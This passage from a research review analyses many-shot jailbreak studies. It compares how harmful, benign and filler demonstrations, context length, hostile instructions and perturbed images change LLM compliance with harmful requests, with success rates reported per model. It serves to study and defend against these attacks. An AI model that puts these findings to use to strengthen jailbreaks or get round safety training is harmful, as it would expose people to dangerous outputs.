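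Other tests support the distinction between the two kinds of head. Masking vulnerability heads reduced the variance in accuracy loss between positions by 12% to 23%, which suggests that these heads contribute to the position effect. It also lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than random masking did, as expected if the earlier vulnerability heads feed the later susceptible heads.

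The susceptible heads seem less specific to one task than the vulnerability heads. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads and 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, since the model has more than a thousand. Masking the susceptible heads found on the word task also improved accuracy on corrupted operator prompts, by 3.8% on average.

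Masking the susceptible heads has a less convincing effect on the model's uncertainty. Jiao and colleagues measured how evenly Qwen3-4B spread its probability over possible next tokens as it reasoned. A corrupted demonstration raised this measure from 0.095 to 0.116, and masking five susceptible heads lowered it only to 0.112, about a fifth of the way back.

### Heads that copy false answers

Research on classification had already linked late attention heads to the effect of wrong examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models demonstrations with correct or consistently flipped labels on 14 datasets, and used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers. On all but two datasets, it diverged between layers 13 and 14, and accuracy with flipped labels then declined.

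Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 raised its average accuracy with flipped labels from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues call this pattern overthinking, because the later layers make the answer worse. Removing only the late layers' attention heads helped almost as much as removing the whole layers. The benefit was much smaller in GPT-NeoX, where stopping early raised accuracy from 45.2% to 46.1%.

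They traced part of the effect to what they call false induction heads. Suppose the restaurant owner labels every complaint "positive". When a new complaint arrives, a false induction head attends to the labels after earlier complaints and raises the probability of "positive". Halawi and colleagues searched for these heads with the following score:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of possible labels − 1)

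With three possible labels, a head that puts 60% of its attention on labels from the same class and a total of 20% on labels from the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to the labels of every class scores about zero if the classes are balanced.

Halawi and colleagues used a toy task about animals, plants and sports to pick the five highest-scoring attention heads in GPT-J. Masking these heads reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with flipped labels by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell by about 1.3 points. Masking five random heads barely improved accuracy with flipped labels. This is better causal evidence than the masking results from Jiao and colleagues, because Halawi and colleagues also tested prompts with correct labels and picked the heads using a different task.

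Masking the same five heads closed only 15.1% of the gap when half the demonstration labels were correct and half were flipped. False induction heads therefore explain less about mixed prompts than about consistently wrong ones.

The two studies also examine different conflicts. In the classification tests, the false labels contradict what the model learned in training, so an early layer may already contain the right answer. On the operator task, the model has to get the answer from the demonstrations, and the logit lens showed almost no support for either operator in early layers. Both studies suggest that wrong examples gain much of their influence in later layers, but stopping at an early layer would probably help only when the examples contradict what the model learned in training.

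### Why a majority may count for so little

An attention head averages information from the tokens in the prompt, dividing a fixed amount of attention among them, so each new example leaves less for the others. In the probability calculation for the operator prompt, by contrast, every agreeing example multiplied the odds.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced this process in three base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt had six labelled sentences, three for each of two invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Suppose "foo" goes with compliments and "bar" with complaints. Replacing one compliment with a complaint but keeping the label "foo" leaves three complaints labelled "bar" and one labelled "foo".

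Changes like this lowered Qwen3-4B's log-odds of the correct label against the other one by an average of 2.87 nats, which cut the odds by a factor of about 18. Substituting a different sentence of the same class had almost no effect. The size of the shift depends on the prompt. On a new set of prompts, it was 1.80 nats with rare words as labels and 0.95 with symbols.

In Qwen3-4B, about 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call reader heads, compared the new sentence with the earlier ones and copied labels from examples of the same class. Inserting the outputs of just 20 of these heads from the contradictory prompt into the original run reproduced about 60% of the shift. This result fits the late choice described by Jiao and colleagues.

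Each reader head's total attention to matching examples stayed nearly constant as the number of examples grew. One head gave them 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine. Each matching example therefore received less attention, which may be why a larger majority has so little extra effect.

Averaging can't explain the errors by itself, though. If every example had the same weight, one contradictory example in an eight-example prompt would get an eighth of the attention, and the model would still follow the correct rule. To outweigh the other seven, the contradictory example would need more than seven times their average weight. Gao and Gao found that reader heads favour recent examples, but the last example had only about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, counteracted this bias by lowering the probability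 of the most recent label. Unless position has a much larger effect on the operator task, something else must contribute to the errors there, possibly the written reasoning.

The study may also explain why masking had so little effect on Qwen3-4B. Gao and Gao found that removing any single head lowered the margin by at most 0.14 nats, because many heads contribute to it. If the operator task is similar, masking ten heads would leave most of the mechanism in place.

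*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that an attacker can make a single-layer linear transformer predict any number by adding one example. This transformer is much simpler than a language model. It averages over its examples and has learned no way to identify and remove outliers, so a sufficiently extreme example can outweigh all the others. The result is a worst case, because a wrong label or operator can't be made arbitrarily extreme.

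### Larger models and longer prompts

Jiao and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, using at most eight demonstrations, so their results may not apply to larger models or longer prompts. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) found that deeper transformers needed more misleading context before their answers changed, which gives some reason to expect larger models to be more resistant.

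Even large models can be sensitive to one bad example. In *Patterns Over Principles*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models ten examples of a hidden rule and asked for a Python function that implements it. With one noisy example, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, fell from 50.0% to 24.3%. GPT-4o improved on the same cipher, from 68.3% to 75.3%, but fell from 48.0% to 34.7% on a cipher that reverses the alphabet. On rules for changing lists of numbers, both models lost 3 points or less.

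These errors differ from the ones in the operator task. Li and colleagues corrupted the cipher examples by replacing letters at random, so a corrupted example didn't support a rival rule. They also told the models that some examples might be noisy.

Longer prompts seem to help more. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on hidden functions with 64, 256 or 1,024 examples. Between 1/64 and 3/4 of the examples were wrong, so the mildest condition had a single wrong example among 64. Accuracy fell only slightly when less than an eighth were wrong. Warning the models about the errors generally made little difference, so a missing warning may not be the main reason for the failures on the operator task. *MIR-Bench* used different rules, larger models and longer prompts, so its results can't show which of these made the models more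 robust.

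## Do harmless examples weaken harmful ones?

On the operator task, a corrupted demonstration clearly contradicted the correct ones by giving a different answer to the same kind of question. Harmful and harmless demonstrations conflict less directly. If an assistant explains how to make soup and then writes a scam email, both replies fit the rule "answer whatever the user asks".

Dai and Patel tested three hypotheses about which demonstrations affect the compliance rate. The first is that only the total count matters, so a soup recipe has the same effect as a scam email. The second is that only the harmful count matters, so soup recipes have no effect, because the model would have answered those requests anyway. The third is that both counts matter, so benign demonstrations can raise the compliance rate (amplification) or lower it (dilution), with more or less influence than harmful ones.

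An experimenter can replace benign demonstrations with harmful ones while keeping the total number fixed, or add benign demonstrations while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. The table gives the expected change in the compliance rate in each case, assuming that harmful demonstrations raise the rate and that, under amplification, they raise it more than benign ones do.

| Hypothesis | Replace benign with harmful | Add benign |
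|---|---|---|
| Only the total count matters | No change | Rises |
| Only the harmful count matters | Rises | No change |
| Both matter, with amplification | Rises | Rises |
| Both matter, with dilution | Rises | Falls |

Replacing demonstrations can rule out the total-count hypothesis, but only adding benign demonstrations can distinguish between the other hypotheses, because they all predict a rise under replacement.

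### The prompts and the models

Dai and Patel tested four open models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-4-31B, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They took the harmful requests for their demonstrations from RedTeam-2K, a public collection, and used a larger OpenAI model to remove any that weren't explicitly harmful, which left 1,492 harmful demonstrations. The benign requests in the main experiments came from UltraChat, a set of general chatbot conversations mostly unrelated to safety.

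A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers to both kinds of request, so any difference between the two kinds of demonstration is unlikely to come from different models writing the answers. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, each cut to at most 2,000 characters.

The final requests were 1,404 harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. Each model answered every request twice, with different randomly chosen demonstrations, which gave 2,808 replies per condition. WildGuard, an automated classifier, identified the refusals. Even without demonstrations, Llama complied with 33.8% of requests, Gemma with 22.4%, OLMo with 15.7% and GPT-OSS with 10.3%.

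### Replacing benign demonstrations with harmful ones

In the fixed-total experiment, the prompts contained 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations. At each length, Dai and Patel compared harmful fractions of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If only the total count mattered, all five compliance rates would be equal apart from chance. They checked this with a chi-squared test, which compares the number of compliant replies and refusals in each group with the numbers expected if every group had the same rate:

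χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

A larger value makes chance a less plausible explanation for the differences. Dai and Patel ran six tests per model, one for each prompt length, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six and required a p-value below 0.0083.

Llama, Gemma and OLMo met this threshold at every length, and their compliance rates generally rose with the harmful fraction. For Gemma with 128 demonstrations, the p-value was about 10⁻²²⁷. GPT-OSS met the threshold with 8, 32, 64 and 128 demonstrations but not with 4 or 16.

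These results are strong evidence against the total-count hypothesis, at least for the first three models. But the p-values are a poor measure of how much the harmful fraction matters, because with 2,808 replies per group the test can detect very small differences. If a model complied with 10% of requests in four of the groups and 13% in the fifth, χ² would be about 21 and the p-value about 0.0003, which would easily pass the threshold even though the largest difference is only 3 points. GPT-OSS is in roughly this position. Its compliance rate stayed low at every harmful fraction, even where the difference was statistically significant.

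### Adding benign demonstrations

In the more informative experiment, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of benign ones. They put the benign demonstrations first, so the harmful ones were always next to the final request. This rules out the explanation that benign demonstrations dilute harmful ones just by pushing them further from the request.

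Llama and Gemma complied less often as the number of benign demonstrations grew, while the rates for OLMo and GPT-OSS stayed roughly constant. To measure the effect, Dai and Patel fitted a logistic regression to about 42,000 replies per model:

logit P = b₀ + b₁ log(N_h + 1) + b₂ log(N_b + 1)

Here P is the probability of compliance, N_h is the number of harmful demonstrations and N_b is the number of benign ones. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P). The coefficient b₂ measures the effect of benign demonstrations when the harmful count is fixed. It is negative if they dilute the harmful demonstrations, positive if they amplify them and zero if they have no effect.

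For Llama, b₂ is −0.178. Suppose harmful demonstrations have brought its compliance rate to 50%, or odds of 1. Adding 31 benign demonstrations raises N_b + 1 from 1 to 32. With natural logarithms, log 32 is 3.47, so the logit falls by 0.178 × 3.47 = 0.62. This multiplies the odds by 0.54, and the compliance rate falls to 0.54 / 1.54, or about 35%.

The table repeats this calculation for all four models, starting from 50% in one column and from each model's rate without demonstrations in the other. The second starting point is only an illustration, because every prompt in the regression had at least eight harmful demonstrations.

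| Model | b₂ | p-value | 50% becomes | Rate without demonstrations becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 33% | 22.4% → 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | about 10⁻¹²² | 35% | 33.8% → 21.6% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | 49% | 15.7% → 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | 53% | 10.3% → 11.4% |

The dilution in Llama and Gemma is large and statistically significant. The amplification in GPT-OSS is also significant, but tiny. GPT-OSS's compliance rate was low throughout, so the last column is the more realistic one, and 31 benign demonstrations would add about one percentage point. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for b₂ of roughly 0.007 to 0.057, and even the top of that range would raise compliance only from 10.3% to about 12.3%.

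The result for OLMo isn't significant, but its p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.026 to +0.003, so 31 benign demonstrations would lower a rate of 50% by about 2 points at most. This rules out dilution anywhere near as strong as Llama's, and the harmful-count hypothesis is a good approximation for OLMo.

Both intervals treat the replies as independent, although the same 1,404 requests recur in every condition. This hardly matters for Llama or Gemma, but it is a reason for caution about borderline results such as GPT-OSS's. Dai and Patel suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-OSS to resist prompts full of harmful demonstrations, but not mixed prompts. They didn't test this, and the effect, at about one point, may be too small to need an explanation. The clearest amplification was in an early training checkpoint of OLMo, whose b₂ of +0.092 would raise 50% to about 58%.

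Four models are too few to explain why some show dilution and others don't. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Gemma and OLMo have almost the same number of parameters but gave very different results.

### Diminishing returns

Because the regression uses a logarithm, each additional benign demonstration matters less than the one before. According to the fitted equation, about 48 benign demonstrations would halve Llama's odds of complying, and halving them again would take about 2,400 in total. The second figure is far outside the tested range, so it only illustrates the shape of the curve.

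The published tables give b₂ but not b₁, so they don't show how many benign demonstrations would cancel one harmful one. A separate test with 64 demonstrations gives some idea. Compared with using no demonstrations, Llama's compliance rate was 10.5 points lower with 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, 7 points higher with 32 of each, and 17 points higher with 48 harmful and 16 benign.

In the first of these results, the benign demonstrations seem to have more than cancelled the effect of the 16 harmful ones. If only the number of harmful demonstrations mattered, the rate should have risen or stayed the same. Dai and Patel propose that Llama and Gemma infer a "helpful and harmless" persona from the benign demonstrations, even though their requests are unrelated to safety.

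Two models with a similar b₂ can still differ in safety. Benign demonstrations reduced the odds of compliance about as much in Gemma as in Llama, but harmful demonstrations had raised compliance much more in Gemma. With the same mixture of 16 harmful and 48 benign demonstrations, Gemma's compliance rate was still roughly 30 percentage points above its rate without demonstrations.

The fraction of demonstrations that are harmful can't fully explain their effect. If it did, 8 harmful demonstrations among 16 would have the same effect as 32 among 64. In the standard many-shot attack, every demonstration is harmful, yet the attack succeeds more often as the number of demonstrations grows. With OLMo, adding benign demonstrations lowered the harmful fraction but had almost no effect on compliance.

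### Other kinds of harmless request

Besides being harmless, ordinary conversations differ from harmful requests in topic, wording and length, and a model might react to any of these differences. Dai and Patel therefore repeated the fixed-total experiment with benign requests from two other sources.

One was OR-Bench, a collection of requests that resemble dangerous ones but are safe to answer. For the other, they had a model rewrite the harmful requests from RedTeam-2K as harmless ones with the same sentence structure. For example, a request for step-by-step instructions for building a bomb became one for building a PC. They also cut these demonstrations to 1,500 characters to match the lengths of the harmful ones more closely.

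For Llama, Gemma and OLMo, compliance again rose with the fraction of harmful demonstrations. The differences were significant in every test except OLMo with four demonstrations and benign requests from OR-Bench. These models apparently distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even when their topics or wording are similar.

The result for GPT-OSS was weaker. With the rewritten requests, its compliance rate didn't differ significantly between harmful fractions at any prompt length. With OR-Bench, it differed only at 64 or 128 demonstrations. For this model, benign and harmful demonstrations may be nearly interchangeable because neither kind has much effect.

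These tests support the claim that harmful and harmless demonstrations have different effects, but they don't directly replicate dilution. The paper reports the regression only for benign requests from UltraChat. Near-harmful requests might dilute either less or more than ordinary conversation, and a rise with the harmful fraction would be compatible with both.

### Seven multimodal models

*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* also varied the fraction of harmful examples, in seven models that accept images and text: two commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Qwen models and one from Kimi.

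This attack was different because the researchers made small, computed changes to the images, text or both in the harmful demonstrations and the final request to make harmful answers more likely. Even with no demonstrations, image attacks on the seven models succeeded 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 judged whether the replies were harmful, and the results are averages over five runs.

Each prompt in the harmful-fraction experiment had eight demonstrations. The table gives the attack success rates for image attacks on three of the models.

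| Harmful / benign demonstrations | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 6 | 27.1% | 16.6% | 19.3% |
| 4 / 4 | 40.8% | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| 6 / 2 | 52.4% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| 8 / 0 | 57.7% | 44.5% | 47.1% |

The success rate rose with every step, and the same happened for the other models and attack types. The study attributes this to harmful demonstrations pushing the models towards harmful behaviour and benign ones pushing them back. But the experiment can't separate those two effects, because each row of the table has more harmful demonstrations and fewer benign ones than the row above. The success rates would rise down the table even if benign demonstrations had no effect.

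Another experiment in the same paper makes it possible to separate them. It used only harmful demonstrations and varied their number. Comparing its four-demonstration condition with the prompts that had four harmful and four benign demonstrations keeps the harmful count fixed. For image attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, four harmful demonstrations alone gave a success rate of 49.2%, and adding four benign ones lowered it to 40.8%.

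| Model | 4 harmful (image) | 4 harmful + 4 benign (image) | Change, image | Change, text | Change, image and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 54.9% | 51.8% | −3.0 | −4.0 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4% | 46.3% | −5.2 | −2.4 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.2% | 40.8% | −8.4 | −5.0 | −10.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 45.9% | 37.8% | −8.2 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 44.0% | 39.5% | −4.6 | −8.0 | −6.3 |
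| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 30.6% | −3.0 | −0.6 | −6.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 39.3% | 35.1% | −4.2 | −7.5 | −1.7 |

All 21 comparisons show dilution, by an average of 5.5 percentage points. That size is plausible given the earlier results. Llama's coefficient in Dai and Patel's regression implies that four benign demonstrations would lower a rate of 49.2% to about 42%, although Dai and Patel measured compliance instead of attack success and used quite different prompts.

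The comparison also shows that the fixed-total experiment can be misleading, because it changes the benign and harmful counts together. For Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing four benign demonstrations with harmful ones raised the success rate by 16.8 points, from 40.8% to 57.7%. Removing the benign ones accounts for 8.4 of those points, and adding four harmful ones accounts for the other 8.5. For GPT-5.4, the same replacement raised the rate by 13.8 points, but removing the benign demonstrations accounts for only 3.0 of them, so most of the rise comes from adding harmful ones.

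The researchers also spread the demonstrations over several turns of a conversation. Adding six benign demonstrations to two harmful ones then lowered the success rate of the combined image and text attack on Qwen3-VL-8B from 35.8% to 25.7%. The rate also fell in most other comparisons that kept the number of harmful demonstrations equal, but some of the gaps disappeared. Text attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 26.0% of the time with four harmful demonstrations alone and 26.6% with four benign ones added. For the combined attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 37.8% and 38.5%.

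The reported error bars look unreliable, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is chance. For image attacks, each of the seven models has the same standard deviation, to two decimal places, with two harmful and six benign demonstrations as with none. With four harmful and four benign demonstrations, five of the seven models have the same standard deviation as with the four harmful ones alone. Separate sets of runs would almost never produce so many matches. The consistent direction of the 21 differences still suggests dilution, but their exact sizes need replication.

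### What counted as benign

In Dai and Patel's experiments, every benign demonstration was a benign compliance demonstration. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses "benign" much more loosely. Its introduction gives refusal-style responses as an example of demonstrations that reinforce safe behaviour. When describing a defence, its appendix refers to benign responses paired with adversarially altered images, and it lists demonstrations with harmless images and refusals as a separate method.

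The difference matters because only refusal demonstrations directly contradict harmful ones. If some of the benign demonstrations in the multimodal experiment were refusals, or safe replies to altered images, they might lower the attack success rate even in a model that soup recipes wouldn't affect. The paper's theory doesn't help settle this, because it assumes that a safe model is always more likely than a harmful one to give the answer in a benign demonstration. Under that assumption, benign demonstrations can only weaken the effect of harmful ones, and the amplification in the early OLMo checkpoint would be impossible.

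The best evidence that harmless answers weaken harmful ones therefore comes from Llama and Gemma. It covers prompts with up to 32 harmful demonstrations, while a many-shot attack can use hundreds. Adding benign demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, and neither study added neutral text of the same length as a control. The added length could matter in very long prompts. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that harmless and half-harmful contexts in such prompts did at least as much damage as harmful ones, especially in Llama models.

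## Does the content of the examples matter, or only the length of the context?

Kim and colleagues argue that many-shot attacks work mainly because the prompt is long, whatever it contains. They filled prompts with up to about 128,000 tokens of harmful, harmless or meaningless material and compared how often models then answered a harmful request.

### The case for length

Each prompt consisted of an instruction, the filler and then the request. The main fillers were 512 harmful demonstrations, 512 harmless ones, an equal mixture of the two, and 512 demonstrations made of lorem ipsum, an imitation Latin placeholder text. Kim and colleagues also tried repeated demonstrations and continuous prose. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 harmful requests, and ran each experiment five times with the demonstrations in a different order each time.

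In most of the experiments, the instruction was itself meant to turn off the model's safety behaviour. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B with that instruction. The demonstrations average about 250 tokens.

| Demonstrations | Tokens (approx.) | Harmful | Half and half | Harmless | Lorem ipsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 500 | 48.7% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 25.0% |
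| 8 | 2,000 | 4.0% | 29.0% | 89.5% | 60.5% |
| 32 | 8,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| 128 | 32,000 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 256 | 64,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 128,000 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 33.1% | 76.0% |

As the number of demonstrations grows, the success rate peaks early, falls almost to zero and jumps again at the end, whereas for Claude 2.0 it climbed steadily. Kim and colleagues describe the same three phases in other models, with the early peak at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens when the filler is harmful demonstrations.

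The paper's best evidence that length matters comes from varying the number of harmful demonstrations while keeping the total length fixed. At 128,000 tokens, the attack on Llama-3.1-70B succeeded 88.3% of the time with 128 long demonstrations, 84.8% with 512 medium ones and 80.0% with 2,048 short ones. At half that length, the rates were 3.0%, 4.0% and 30.7%, in the same order. Doubling the length changed the success rate much more than a sixteenfold difference in the number of demonstrations did.

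### Problems with the length explanation

The content of the examples strongly affected the results in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it has little influence. With eight demonstrations, switching from harmful to harmless content raised Llama-3.1-70B's success rate from 4.0% to 89.5%. A single harmless demonstration raised it from 3.0% to 83.0%, in a context of only 250 tokens.

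At full length, the order reversed, and harmful demonstrations did much more damage than harmless ones. According to the paper's text, harmless demonstrations produced higher success rates in Llama models at every length, but its detailed results contradict this for the largest model. The kind of continuous prose also mattered at full length, with a success rate of 14.7% after a collection of essays and 95.3% after lorem ipsum.

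The late jump doesn't happen in every model either. With 512 harmful demonstrations and the hostile instruction, Qwen2.5-7B reached 86.6%, but Qwen2.5-14B reached only 14.2% and Qwen2.5-72B only 4.2%. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed at zero. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial model, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time after 512 different harmful demonstrations and 3.0% of the time after one harmless demonstration repeated 512 times.

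Kim and colleagues also tested harmful demonstrations with an ordinary instruction to be helpful. The early peak disappeared, so it probably depends on the hostile instruction. The late jump remained in the same two models. Between 256 and 512 demonstrations, the success rate rose from 4.0% to 78.0% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 10.0% to 92.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the paper reports no results for harmless filler with the ordinary instruction, so it doesn't show that harmless text can defeat safety training without a hostile instruction.

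The success rates need some caution because they are close to compliance rates. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the model had accepted or rejected each request, and told it to treat acceptance as probably harmful. A model that produced nonsense at the edge of its context window might count as having accepted.

### Irrelevant text in other studies

Length affects models even when the added text has no content. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, added filler between the information needed for a problem and the question about it. With prompts extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still recited the original problem exactly in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy dropped by 24.2%.

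Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the relevant text. In that last test, the only difference from a short prompt was the distance between the information and the question. This is the clearest evidence that length has an effect of its own, though it concerns accuracy and not refusals. The size of the effect varied widely. On one set of multiple-choice questions, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 1 point and Claude 3.5's by almost 68.

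Longer context can make a model refuse harmful tasks more or less often, depending on the model. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% (the paper's abstract and results section give different figures). GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

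Fewer refusals didn't necessarily mean more harm. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it was nearly useless to an attacker. Measuring only refusals would have made this look like a safety failure.

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, found that models gave harmful answers more often in long, harmless contexts. On 80 requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The added text in these tests was related to the request. Unrelated web code of the same length had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B, although Shah and colleagues say that length itself is a primary cause. The effect was also much weaker when the request came at the end of the prompt, where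 many-shot attacks put it.

Length may matter more when a harmful request is hard to recognise. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2 on 520 harmful requests, either stated plainly or split into pieces that the model had to combine. For the split requests, the average share of safe replies fell from 80.6% with no added context to 47.3% with 64,000 tokens. The models were safer on plainly stated requests at every length, and the gap widened as the context grew. The final request in a many-shot attack is usually stated plainly, so the drop for split requests probably overstates the effect of length in such attacks.

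### Stable averages can hide changed answers

An average can also conceal the effect of irrelevant text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words before ordinary benchmark questions and tested eight models, sampling 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without it. They define instability as the average size of the change in accuracy, ignoring its direction:

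instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N

Here Δᵢ is the change in the model's accuracy on question i, and N is the number of questions. If a model's accuracy rises by 40 points on one question, falls by 40 on another and stays the same on two more, its average accuracy doesn't change, but its instability is 20 points. Random sampling produces some instability even when the context has no effect, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this sampling instability and subtracted it.

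GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, while its instability reached 4.9 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average, but its instability was 11.3 points. Its accuracy fell by 53.2 points on the tenth of questions where it lost the most. Across the models, the tenth of questions with the largest gains and the tenth with the largest losses together accounted for 88.3% of the change. Different models changed their answers to different questions, so the failures would be hard to predict from the questions alone.

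Instability generally grew with length, but even ten tokens of invented text, or three or four words, had a measurable effect. For GPT-5.5, the loss on the worst-affected questions stopped growing after about 100 tokens. Some of the instability therefore comes from having any extra text in the prompt, rather than from the context being long. Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before answering sharply reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

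Zhang and colleagues didn't test harmful requests, but if refusals are similarly unstable, the choice of requests could strongly affect what a safety experiment finds. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models had refused without examples, so compliance started at zero. If added text reversed 20% of a model's refusals and 20% of its compliant answers, compliance would rise from zero to 20%. From the 33.8% that Llama-3.1-8B showed in the experiments by Dai and Patel, it would rise only to about 40%, because some compliant answers would turn into refusals.

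### Why the studies disagree

Dai and Patel and *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* both report experiments that keep the total number of demonstrations fixed and vary the fraction that are harmful. Models generally complied with harmful requests more often as that fraction rose. Length is unlikely to explain this, since replacing one demonstration with another changes the length only slightly.

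The table compares Dai and Patel's set-up with that of Kim and colleagues.

| | Kim and colleagues | Dai and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Usually hostile to safety | None described |
| Harmful answers in the examples | From public datasets | Newly generated |
| Format | Text with speaker labels | Earlier turns of a chat |
| Final requests | 50 that models had refused | 1,404, some of which models already answered |
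| Longest prompt | About 128,000 tokens | Roughly 64,000 tokens at most |

The last figure for Dai and Patel is an estimate, based on 128 demonstrations of up to 2,000 characters at about four characters per token. Their prompts were therefore too short to reach the late jump, which in Llama-3.1-70B happened somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. In Dai and Patel's experiments, harmful demonstrations raised the model's compliance rate. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, with the ordinary instruction, the model answered none of the 50 requests after any number of harmful demonstrations from 1 to 512. With the hostile instruction and the same demonstrations, the success rate peaked at 10.0% after two demonstrations and was zero from four onwards. The hostile instruction therefore can't explain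 why the harmful demonstrations had so little effect.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a many-shot attack may work only if its harmful examples are new to the model. Their examples came from public datasets, and if safety training had used similar ones, the attack's examples might have prompted the model to refuse. This would also fit their finding that harmful examples did more damage than harmless ones to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. But they didn't test newly written examples, so this is a guess.

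A success rate of zero doesn't prove that the harmful examples had no influence. Kim and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and it fell steadily while the success rate stayed near zero. They treat this as a reason to distrust negative log-likelihood, which tends to fall in longer contexts anyway, but the fall could also reflect a real effect too small to show up in 50 replies.

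An experiment could separate the effect of length from that of content by keeping a fixed number of harmful demonstrations next to the final request and changing what comes before them. The harmful demonstrations would follow either nothing, benign demonstrations, or neutral text with as many tokens as the benign demonstrations. Comparing neutral text with nothing would measure the effect of length, and comparing it with benign demonstrations would measure the effect of content. Running the experiment with and without a hostile instruction, at prompt lengths up to the model's limit, would also show whether the two studies disagree because of their instructions or their prompt lengths.

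### Benign examples add evidence and length

The theory in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* has no place for length. It treats each harmful demonstration as adding α to the log-odds of harmful behaviour, and each benign one as subtracting β. Meaningless text would have no effect. A more realistic version would add a term for the total number of tokens, T:

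log-odds = starting value + αN_h − βN_b + g(T)

Here N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and benign demonstrations, and g(T) is the effect of length, which could be positive or negative. Suppose each benign demonstration lowers the log-odds by β = 0.05 through its content, and every 1,000 tokens raise them by 0.1. Overall, a benign demonstration of 250 tokens would lower the log-odds by 0.025, while one of 1,000 tokens would raise them by 0.05. The same kind of example could therefore cause dilution when short and amplification when long.

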